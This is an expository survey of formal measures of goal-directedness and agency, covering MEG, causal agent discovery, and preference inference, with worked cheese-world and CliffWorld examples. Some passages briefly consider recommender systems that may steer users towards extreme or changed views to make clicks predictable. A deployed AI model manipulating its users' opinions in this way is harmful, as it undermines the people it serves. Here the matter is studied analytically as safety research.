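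The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, penalizes computing time as well as length. It therefore penalizes a device for the time it spends planning, but doesn't penalize an agent for solving the Bellman equation. This creates the opposite problem. Everything may start to look like an agent, because an observer can redescribe a device as an agent that values following the device's rule. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of a utility function from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). For a 20-bit goal, the weight falls from about one in a million to one in a trillion. They offer the factor of 2 in the exponent as an example and don't derive it, and another number would move the border between agents and devices.

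In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) seek a measure that is easier to compute. They replace the device mixture with policies drawn at random, and the agent mixture with policies that are nearly optimal for randomly drawn rewards. They train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier gives a policy probability q of belonging to the nearly optimal group, the policy's goal-directedness is q/(1 − q), so a q of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

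In 10,000 small random environments, the most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which high-scoring policies did less often. But a random table of actions is a much weaker alternative explanation than a simple device. A wall-follower also keeps moving, so this clue alone would presumably make it look goal-directed.

Xu and Rivera also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B with feedback on either every token (a word or part of a word) of a text or only a few. A classifier could tell these versions apart from their internal activity, even when their training texts differed from those it had learned on. This result is only indirect evidence about goals, since a model that gets feedback on one random token is still learning to predict text.

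### Preferences and irrationality

Inverse reinforcement learning has a deeper problem when the system makes systematic mistakes. If a man wants to give up smoking but buys a packet every evening, an observer who assumes his errors are random will conclude that he wants to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has to infer both what someone wants and how rational they are.

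Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person's policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π. Every reward fits with some planner, because the planner may ignore the reward and produce π anyway. Watching the person in more situations won't narrow down the reward, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

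Normally, one would choose the simplest explanation. But three absurd ones are also very simple:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless of the reward.
- The person wants only to do what π prescribes, and the planner picks whatever gives the most reward at once.
- The person wants only to avoid doing what π prescribes, and the planner picks whatever gives the least reward at once.

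The proof starts with the simplest pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three absurd pairs, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest pair. Another short piece of code negates both p and R, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who skilfully pursues a goal from someone who wants the opposite and always makes the worst choice. Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalizing computing time doesn't remove the difficulty, although for two of the absurd pairs this requires a planner that can read the reward function's code.

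They also argue that a sensible account of a person is considerably longer than these absurd ones, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such effects and specify which are mistakes.

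This part is a conjecture, and it is less convincing. An absurd pair contains π, and the shortest way to write π might be to run the person's real planner on their real reward. The real pair would then be slightly shorter than the absurd ones. Physics has a similar problem. A law that lists everything that happens would "explain" the universe without being much longer than the best explanation, but this hardly shows that physicists are wrong to look for simple laws.

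This reply doesn't deal with the minus signs. They add only a few bits, so preferring the real pair would depend on a tiny difference in length, which another programming language might reverse. The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because anyone who wants to help a person has to divide the person's behaviour into wishes and mistakes, even though one can predict the behaviour without doing so.

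Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what people want and what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about each other's motives. Orseau and colleagues make such an assumption when they model agents as mostly rational with random errors. They class a planner that ignores its reward as a device, and their short list of goals excludes a desire to follow one's own rule.

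However, the formula does not completely rule out reversed goals, because ε can be anything up to 1. If there are only two possible actions and one is always best, the formula gives the same result for k best actions as for T − k. A machine that always runs away from the red balloon then fits the goal of reaching it as well as a machine that always approaches. With four actions the effect is weaker, because the model spreads wrong moves over three directions. A prior that favoured small error rates would help, but using one means assuming in advance that agents are fairly competent.

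Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside a system might settle some of these cases. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand, and calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are even better. The two goals are opposite here, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But a variable labelled "probability of winning" is evidence only if it represents that probability.

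## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt, introduces a measure of how strongly a system pursues a goal. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) and base it on Dennett's intentional stance. MEG scores a system by how much better an observer can predict its actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Orseau, McGill and Legg instead calculate how sure an observer should be that a system pursues a goal.

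### The cheese world

A mouse sits in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then goes left or right. MacDermott and colleagues describe this with a causal Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. S is the side the cheese is on, D is the direction the mouse takes, and T is whether it gets the cheese. S affects D, and both affect T.

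Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on. The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose a utility function. Here it is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Find every expected utility that some policy could attain. These run from −1 for always missing the cheese to +1 for always getting it.
3. For each of these values, take the most random policy that attains it, meaning the one with the highest entropy. For 0.6, this is the policy of going to the cheese 80% of the time on both sides. A mouse that always found the cheese on the right but only 60% of the time on the left would also average 0.6, but its choices would be less random.
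4. Among all these policies, find the one that best predicts what the mouse does, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's action. The 80% policy does best, with 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
5. Subtract the result for uniform guessing, which is ln ½ = −0.69. This leaves 0.19.

The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses natural logarithms, so that 0.69 nats equal 1 bit. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, because the best policy in the set predicts it perfectly. In general,

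MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π[ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | observation) − ln(1/|D|) ) ],

where π is the observed policy, π′ is any of the policies from step 3, the sum covers all the system's decisions, and |D| is the number of options at each. MacDermott and colleagues work out the scores for the 80% mouse and the perfect one. The others in the table follow from the same formula.

| What the mouse does | Expected utility | MEG in nats |
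|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Goes to the cheese 60% of the time | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | −1 | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes right is completely predictable, but it scores 0 because assuming that it wants or dislikes cheese predicts its moves no better than a coin toss does. The measure therefore does not count regular behaviour alone as pursuit of this particular goal.

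The choice of the most random policy follows the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Under this principle, a modeller assumes nothing beyond the stated requirement, which here is a certain level of success. For a single decision, the result is a Boltzmann policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents how rational the system is. A system with a β of 0 chooses at random, one with a very large β almost always chooses the best action, and one with a negative β favours bad actions. For the 80% mouse, β is ln 2. Under a Boltzmann policy, mistakes that lose more expected utility are rarer, whereas Orseau and colleagues' error rate treats all mistakes alike.

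*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the same form another way, from conditions on choice. One condition is that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. The paper warns against using the form where this condition fails, which can happen when some actions are closely related. If the cheese world had two identical tunnels to the left and one to the right, the mouse that always finds the cheese would score 0.75 instead of 0.69, although it would be no better at finding cheese.

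One can read the score as evidence that the mouse is after the cheese rather than moving at random. Each trial with the perfect mouse doubles the odds, so ten trials raise even odds to 1,024 to 1. Ten trials with the 80% mouse typically raise them to about 7 to 1. But random movement is a weak alternative. The rule "go to the side where the cheese is" predicts the perfect mouse's behavior just as well without assuming a goal, and MEG has no equivalent of the device hypothesis against which Orseau and colleagues would test the goal-directed explanation.

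### Easy goals and avoided goals

Utility functions have no natural unit, so a score should not depend on whether the cheese is worth 1 or 100. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. The method they adapted, Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy approach to inverse reinforcement learning, lacks this property when applied directly to a known utility function. With β fixed at 1, the average log probability for the perfect mouse is −0.13 if the utilities are ±1 and −0.018 if they are ±2. In MEG, β can vary, so halving it cancels the doubling of the utilities.

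The multiplier can also be negative, so the mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always finds it. By the textbook definition, if the performance measure rewards cheese, the mouse that finds it is perfectly rational and the mouse that avoids it performs as badly as possible. MacDermott and colleagues defend the equal scores, arguing that neither performance is likely to be an accident. They suggest that anyone who dislikes this result could make the score negative for policies that do worse than random. The sign matters less when the observer doesn't know the goal, because a mouse that reliably avoids cheese may want to avoid it.

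MEG provably lies between 0 and the sum of ln |D| over all decisions. It is never negative because uniform guessing is always one of the policies in step 3. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. An optimal policy scores less when several actions are equally good. If n of A possible actions are equally good and the rest are worse, a mouse that always picks a good one scores ln(A/n). For example, if three of four tunnels lead to cheese, a mouse that always gets the cheese scores ln(4/3), or 0.29, while a mouse that always takes the fourth tunnel scores ln 4, or 1.39. A mouse choosing at random would usually get the cheese, so always getting it is weak evidence that the mouse is trying to, while always missing it is strong evidence that the mouse is trying to avoid it.

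A third result is that a system scores 0 for any utility function it can't affect. If nothing the system does makes a difference, all policies have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is uniform guessing. That policy can't predict the system's behavior better than the baseline, which is also uniform guessing. The performance measures that made every policy rational, because they were constant or depended only on the weather, therefore give every policy a score of 0.

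Everitt and colleagues later objected that this measure and several others equate goal-directedness with task performance and ignore differences in capability. Suppose a mouse can't see the cheese, smells it on the wrong side one time in five, and always follows its nose. It finds the cheese 80% of the time, so MEG gives it 0.19. The capability-based measure would give it a full score of 1, because it does as well as its nose allows. MEG can also give the mouse a full score, 0.69, if the modeller adds the smell to the model as the mouse's observation, because following the smell is then the only optimal policy. Poor planning is much harder to account for this way than poor senses, because the modeller would need to know what the system was unable to work out.

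### When the goal is unknown

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing which. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown direction. In such cases, they calculate MEG for every utility function in a chosen class and take the highest score. The class can contain all functions of certain target variables. If the target variable is T, which represents whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three kinds of utility function matter, because scale makes no difference. The mouse may prefer to get the cheese, prefer not to get it, or not care.

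The result depends heavily on the target. If the target is the mouse's final position, left or right, the mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0. It ends up on each side half the time, so assuming it prefers one side predicts its position no better than chance. The mouse that always goes right now scores 0.69. To detect the first mouse's goal, the target must include the cheese's position as well as the mouse's. The same applies to systems that follow instructions. A robot that goes to whichever room its owner names has no preferred room, so the measure detects its goal only if the target includes the owner's request.

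Systems often pursue one thing for the sake of another, and MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about this. Let M be an intermediate variable that carries all the information connecting the system's decisions D with a later variable T. Then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_M(D).

The proof assigns each value m of M the expected utility of T given m, U_M(m) = Σ_t P(t | m) U_T(t). Every policy then has the same expected utility under U_M as under U_T. So every goal concerning T has an equivalent goal concerning M, and the highest score over goals for M is at least as high as the highest score over goals for T.

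If a mouse eats cheese only to end its hunger, and its choice affects its hunger only through the cheese, it must score at least as high for cheese as for hunger. An observer therefore doesn't have to look far into the future. A system with a goal for next week also appears to have one for tomorrow, as long as the target covers everything about tomorrow through which the system's actions affect next week's outcome. For the same reason, a high score doesn't show that the observer has found the system's ultimate goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants the cheese or only wants to stop being hungry, and MEG can't distinguish the two in this case.

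The condition on M is strict, so the perfect mouse can use its position to get the cheese and still score 0 for position. Its position doesn't carry all the relevant information, because the side the cheese is on influences both the mouse's choice and its success.

### Calculating the score

In a Markov decision process, the most random policy for each level of success is unique, and one can find it with a softened version of the Bellman equation:

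Q_t(d | s) = E[ U_t + (1/β) ln Σ_d′ exp(β Q_{t+1}(d′ | s′)) ].

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and Q_t(d | s) is the value of taking action d in state s at step t. The logarithm replaces the usual maximum over next actions and approaches it as β grows. The policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β Q_t(d | s)). MacDermott and colleagues then search for the right β.

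1. Start with any β and work backwards from the last step to find the policy.
2. Compare its expected utility with that of the observed policy.
3. If the observed policy does better, raise β. If it does worse, lower β.
4. Repeat until the two match, then compare the policy's predictions with uniform guessing.

For the 80% mouse, the search stops at β = ln 2, where both expected utilities are 0.6. For a perfect mouse, β would rise without limit, but the score would approach 0.69.

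The equation also implies that, for a known utility function in a given MDP, two policies with the same expected utility always have the same MEG, however different their behaviour. This bears on Everitt and colleagues' objection. The log probability of an action is β Q_t(d | s) minus the log-sum term for the present state, while β Q_t itself contains the expected log-sum term for the next state. When the log probabilities are added up over a run, the terms for successive steps cancel, leaving β times the observed policy's expected utility minus a quantity that depends only on β and the starting state. MEG is 0 when expected utility equals that of random play and rises as expected utility moves away from that level in either direction.

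When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm represents it as a neural network and adjusts the network together with β. This search can stop before it finds the best function, so its result is only a lower bound on goal-directedness.

### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind blows it one square further up than it intended. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For the unknown-utility version, the network could represent utility functions of the agent's state but not of its actions.

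One experiment used an optimal policy modified to choose a random action with probability ε. The table gives some of the goal-directedness scores in nats. The scores for unknown utility are averages over several runs.

| Share of random actions, ε | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
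| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to 0 as the policy approaches random movement, as MacDermott and colleagues expected. (The slight rise at the end of the middle column may be numerical error.) The gap between the columns is more surprising. With one random action in ten, the score for the actual reward is only 2.4, while the optimal policy for a one-square goal scores 37.8 in the other experiment. This is likely because occasional slips next to the cliff give the policy a low reward, and a Boltzmann-type policy with the same reward would spread its mistakes quite differently. The network can learn a utility function that penalises the slips less, which predicts the behaviour much better.

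The other experiment varied the difficulty of the task by enlarging the goal from one square to four, always with an optimal policy.

| Goal squares | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies are perfectly rational by the textbook definition, but the policy for a three-square goal gets less than half the score of the policy for a single square. More policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. MacDermott and colleagues say the score falls as the goal gets easier, although it rises slightly from three squares to four.

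The score for unknown utility hardly changes, because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares even when there are others. Its behaviour therefore looks aimed at only those squares, which is a harder goal to achieve by accident. That is a sensible reading of the behaviour, but it's not the goal the experimenters set. With one goal square, the unknown-utility score should be at least as high as the known-utility score, provided the network can represent the actual reward. It is lower, at 34.3 against 37.8, so the search evidently missed the best utility function.

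### The missing cheese, the stone and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard tested the definition on altered versions of the cheese world, including one with no cheese. The mouse in that world can't affect whether it gets cheese, so every policy scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard nevertheless conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence, because every policy is equally good at getting the cheese and even a mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible. They acknowledge the zero score in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that world, so all policies are still equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This reply treats the score as a ranking of the available policies, but a score of 0 means there is no evidence that the mouse is goal-directed towards the cheese.

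A score of 0 doesn't mean the mouse has no interest in cheese, because a hungry mouse that searches an empty grid also gets 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that the goal is absent. An observer can get that evidence by putting out some cheese. If there is cheese half the time, and the mouse always goes to it when it's there, the mouse scores 0.35 on average.

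Another version replaces the mouse with a stone. Since the stone can't move, its behaviour is again as good as any other open to it, though Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the result about influence may already cover this case. It does if the modeller gives the stone only one option, because the maximum score is then ln 1 = 0. But if the modeller lists three options (left, right and staying put) and records that the stone always stays put, its record matches that of a system that could have taken the cheese but never did. The most random policy that always misses the cheese splits its choices equally between staying put and going the wrong way, and it predicts the stone better than uniform guessing over all three options does. The stone scores ln(3/2), or 0.41, for avoiding cheese, so the formula gives the right answer only if the modeller has already worked out what the stone can do.

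In a third version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the result about influence applies depends on the formalisation, since the two directions may lead to different states with the same utility. Strictly speaking, they are right, because the result requires that no causal path lead from the mouse's choice to the utility, and a modeller might draw one through the mouse's route. But the score is 0 anyway, because all policies have the same expected utility, which is all the proof requires. The score would change only if the target included which side the mouse falls in from. A mouse that always goes left would then score 0.69 for wanting to fall in from the left.

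The case of two mice is harder to model. Each mouse responds to what the other does, so the arrows between their decisions form a loop, and a causal Bayesian network can't contain loops. Models from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One could instead treat the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the environment and let each mouse respond only to the other's earlier moves. That removes the loop, but the first mouse's score then holds only against that policy.

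### Practical limits

MEG avoids the triviality argument only if the target excludes the system's own actions, so it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. An observer can also miss the variable that matters. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid. When the grid offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. A utility function that includes the key could account for this preference, but one that rewards only reaching the goal can't, because both routes satisfy it equally well.

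The CliffWorld experiments ran on a laptop, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that calculating MEG may be infeasible for systems with many more variables. It also requires being able to run other policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour isn't enough. The researchers hoped to apply MEG inside neural networks, with utility functions that depend on a network's hidden states. Xu and Rivera's measure takes less computation. One version compares policies for ordinary rewards with policies for rewards that are close to zero in most states. The second kind of reward should require more planning ahead.

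MEG also depends on the situations in which the observer sees the system. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different places and get very different MEG scores, even though they would act identically if put in the same place. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether agents still choose like Boltzmann policies in situations unlike their training. The researchers train agents in two stages to seek objects of particular colours and shapes, then have them choose between pairs of objects. They use three quarters of the data to give each object a score, and use the scores to predict which object in each remaining pair the agent will choose more often. Under the Boltzmann model, an agent that chooses A over B 80% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time, should choose A over C 94% of the time.

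MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's true goals should still predict its behaviour when its surroundings change, while spurious goals predict it only in familiar conditions. If the cheese were always next to a lamp, a mouse that wanted the lamp would score 0.69 for cheese. An observer would have to move the lamp to tell which of the two the mouse wanted.

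## The causal definition of an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining an agent by experiment, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

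### Variables and their mechanisms

An experimenter can test whether a causal graph should have an arrow from W to V by holding all the other variables fixed, forcing W to take one value and then another, and checking whether V changes. Forcing W to take the value w is called an intervention, written do(W = w), and it overrides whatever normally determines W.

Kenton and colleagues give every ordinary variable a partner, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its direct causes. In their main example, a mouse starts on the middle one of three squares and the floor is icy. The ordinary variables are the direction the mouse chooses (D), the square it ends up on (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). D affects X, and X affects U. A tilde marks the mechanisms:

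- D̃ is the mouse's decision rule.
- X̃ is the iciness of the floor. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side.
- Ũ is the cheese distribution. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

Researchers who use causal models often assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. Kenton and colleagues allow arrows between mechanisms and use these arrows to recognise agents. An arrow from Ũ to D̃ means that changing what an action leads to also changes the rule that selects the action. It points the opposite way to the arrows from D to X to U, as one would expect if the mouse chooses its direction to get the cheese.

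The mouse can adapt only to changes it can learn about. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine putting it in the same world repeatedly and letting it change its rule only between rounds. An intervention on a mechanism applies in every round, and the experimenter records the mouse's rule once it has settled. An intervention on an ordinary variable, such as pushing the mouse to the left, happens in a single round after the rule has settled, when the mouse can no longer change it.

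### Finding the agent on the ice

A mouse that tries to go right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), because it can either reach the right square and find the cheese there, or slip to the left square and find it there. With the original settings, this probability is 0.70, compared with 0.30 for trying to go left.

The first algorithm uses experiments to find the arrows. Forcing the mouse's choice, D, changes its position, X, so an arrow runs from D to X. Forcing D while holding X fixed doesn't change U, so D affects U only through X. Forcing the mouse to follow a different rule doesn't change the ice or the cheese distribution, so no arrows run from D̃ to X̃ or Ũ. The remaining experiments test whether the mouse's rule responds to the other two mechanisms, and why.

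| Intervention | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Mouse's rule | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right | Starting point |
| Move most of the cheese to the left (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left | Arrow from Ũ to D̃ |
| Make the floor more slippery (p = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left | Arrow from X̃ to D̃ |
| Give cheese half the time wherever the mouse ends up, then vary p | 0.50 | 0.50 | No change | The mouse cares about its position only because of the cheese |
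| Make the mouse always slide to the right, then vary q | q | q | No change | The mouse responds to the cheese distribution only if its choice matters |

The experimenter has to choose values that change which action is best. Changing p from 0.75 to 0.95 would not help, because going right would still be best. If q were 0.5, no change to the ice would affect the choice. The algorithm therefore tries every combination of settings.

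The last two rows of the table separate goals from means. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from W̃ to Ṽ terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects anything further along.
2. Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when V no longer affects anything further along.

The arrow from Ũ meets both conditions. It meets the first automatically because nothing in the model comes after the cheese. The arrow from X̃ fails the first condition, as the fourth row shows.

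A second algorithm then labels the variables. If a terminal arrow runs from W̃ to Ṽ, V is a decision and W is a utility. All other variables are chance variables, and decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. Here the algorithm correctly labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable. The resulting graph doesn't include the utility function, however. A mouse that always tried to avoid the cheese would change sides after the same interventions and produce the same graph.

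### When the method is guaranteed to work

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct graph, including which decisions and utilities belong to which agent, under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, in which the decisions affect the utilities, and different agents don't share a utility.
2. Agents choose optimally in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
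3. An agent with several equally good rules always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The proof that the method finds every decision starts from the first assumption, which says that some path leads from a decision D to one of the agent's utilities. The fifth assumption lets the experimenter copy the value of D along this path, so that the agent gets 1 for choosing 1 and 0 for choosing 0. An optimal agent then chooses 1. If the experimenter reverses the reward, the agent switches to 0, and this change reveals the arrow. If the experimenter then disconnects D from its effects, all rules are equally good and the agent has no reason to switch, so the arrow is terminal.

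The fourth assumption, that only decisions behave like decisions, rules out false positives. The theorem therefore shows that the method works on systems that consist of agents and chance events, but not that everything the method picks out deserves to be called an agent. The method can find a decision without all the assumptions, as long as the model includes something the agent cares about and the experimenter can change the agent's best policy in a way the agent can respond to, but it may then produce false positives.

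Kenton and colleagues give two cases that violate the first assumption. If a robot and a person share a utility, the method treats them as one agent. It can also miss an agent that benefits from its decision only through someone else's response. Suppose a manager's praise matters only to a worker, whose effort benefits the manager. A policy of praising hard work helps the manager by making the worker try harder, but the praise comes after the effort, so the method would classify the praise as chance.

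### A lookup table and a planner

Suppose two machines take the mouse's place. One has a lookup table with a single entry, "go right". The other uses p and q to calculate the chance of cheese in each direction, then goes in the direction with the higher chance. The table below shows their choices and how often they get the cheese.

| Machine | Original settings | Most of the cheese on the left | More slippery floor |
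|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Right, 70% | Right, 30% | Right, 30% |
| Planner | Right, 70% | Left, 70% | Left, 70% |

The two machines behave identically under the original settings. Both are perfectly rational in the textbook sense if the performance measure rewards cheese, but only the planner is an agent under the causal definition.

Kenton and colleagues raise a similar objection to Orseau, McGill and Legg's method, which considers only what a system does and so may classify an accidentally optimal rock as an agent. They add that a choice between two actions is so simple that describing it in terms of a goal can't shorten the description. The objection about accidents is less serious if the observer can change the environment during the observations, as the causal definition requires, because a system with a fixed rule would then start making mistakes.

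But the definition doesn't require planning. If a much larger table had an entry for every combination of p and q and could read both settings, it would change sides exactly when the planner does, and so pass the same tests.

### Before or after training

Suppose a developer trains a neural network on the icy floor, where it learns to go right, and then freezes it so that it can't learn any more. If the experimenter had moved most of the cheese to the left before training, the network would have learned to go left. If the experimenter moves the cheese after training, the network still goes right. The cheese distribution affects the policy only if it changes before training. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

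They treat the thermostat the same way. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. If the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently. The thermostat is therefore an agent only together with its design process.

Manufactured objects therefore satisfy the definition easily when they are considered together with the process that made them. A locksmith would have cut a key differently for a different lock, so the key and its making together also pass the test, although it seems more natural to call the locksmith the agent. Roman Leventov, in a comment on *Discovering agents*, objects that most people think of agents as physical systems and will find it strange to call "a system with its creation process" an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard the result as an insight, because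 simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

In a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. He suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that adapt by themselves, as people do, instead of inheriting their agency from evolution, design or training.

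Language models are harder to classify because they can respond to new information without retraining. If the prompt explains that a command now deletes files instead of saving them, a model may stop using that command. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They place language models among those that learn from others, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt.

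"Policy" has a narrower meaning in the causal definition than in the textbook. Russell and Norvig's agent function covers every possible history, so a mouse that learns over a thousand rounds has one agent function throughout, which includes its learning. By "policy", Kenton and colleagues mean the rule the mouse follows within a round after it has learned. A frozen language model also has a single agent function, but it may follow different rules after different prompts. To apply the causal definition to such a model, someone has to decide where one round ends and the next begins.

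With several agents, it also matters which of them know about an intervention. Earlier work on causal games assumed that either all agents knew about an intervention before choosing their policies or none did. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to agents that know about only some of the interventions, such as a firm that hears of a new tax before its rival does.

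### What the graphs can reveal about AI systems

The timing of training also affects safety analysis. Recommendation systems may push users towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and others proposed rewarding a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. Their causal graph seemed to show that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

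Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. Developers often fit such models to past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and then the policy that training produces. The recommender would therefore adapt to how its recommendations influence people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. The original graph had no mechanisms, so it looked the same whether or not the developers fitted the model to clicks.

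In another example, a "critic" estimates the reward for each action and an "actor" takes the action with the highest estimate. A graph that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly suggests that the system isn't trying to influence its environment. The method identifies both as agents. The actor follows the critic's estimates, and the critic tries to make those estimates match the actual reward. Together they pursue a high reward, though neither needs to aim for one by itself.

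### Adaptation and rationality

Russell and Norvig judge a policy by its expected performance in a given environment, with a given performance measure. Applying the causal definition requires a policy for each of many altered environments and a comparison of those policies. Kenton and colleagues call this definition fully consistent with the usual view that agents choose policies to optimise an objective, but it can be applied without knowing in advance which variables are decisions or what the objective is.

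The causal definition also avoids the problem that every policy is rational for some performance measure, because inventing a measure that favours "go right" won't make the lookup table change its choice when the cheese moves. Nor does an agent need to be rational under this definition. A mouse that switched sides only 60% of the time after the cheese moved would still have adapted, although the theorem about correct recovery, which assumes optimal choices, wouldn't cover it.

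The drawback is that the definition can't detect a goal of acting in a certain way regardless of the results. A witness who would tell the truth whatever happened doesn't adapt to consequences, so the testimony isn't a decision by this test. Leventov suggests that "consequentialist" would be a better word than "agent" for what the paper defines, and this example supports him. He also doubts that the definition improves much on Russell and Norvig's classification of agents, which treats agency as a matter of degree.

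### A yes-or-no verdict and labels made by hand

The algorithm draws an arrow whenever an intervention changes the decision rule at all. A mouse that goes right 80% of the time and drops to 79% when the cheese moves gets the same arrow as one that switches sides completely. In an appendix, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* criticises this yes-or-no classification and argues that a continuous score fits Dennett's view of agency better. MacDermott and Everitt co-wrote both papers.

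*Agency from a causal perspective* suggests measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change. One measure of how well it adapts is regret, the gap between the system's result and the best possible one. When the cheese moves to the left, the lookup table gets it 30% of the time and the best possible rate is 70%, so its regret is 0.4. The planner's regret is 0.

The appendix's more serious objection is that the paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism, and whether the algorithm finds an agent can depend on this. In the cheese world that *Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses, the mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes there. A modeller can use ordinary variables alone, or label the cheese's position and the mouse's response as mechanisms. The causal structure is essentially the same, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the version with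 mechanisms. The same problem arises for the large lookup table, whose rule changes with p and q if they are mechanisms, but is a single fixed way of responding to them if they are ordinary observations.

In reply to Carey, Everitt accepted that the method relies on such a division, but argued that repetition provides a natural one. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* illustrates this with a program that repeatedly chooses a slot machine and receives a reward. The first round's choice and reward affect the program's rule for the second round. If the modeller leaves out the first round and merges the mechanisms of the two rounds, an arrow remains from the reward mechanism to the program's rule. Ordinary variables then represent what happens within a round, while mechanisms govern all the rounds.

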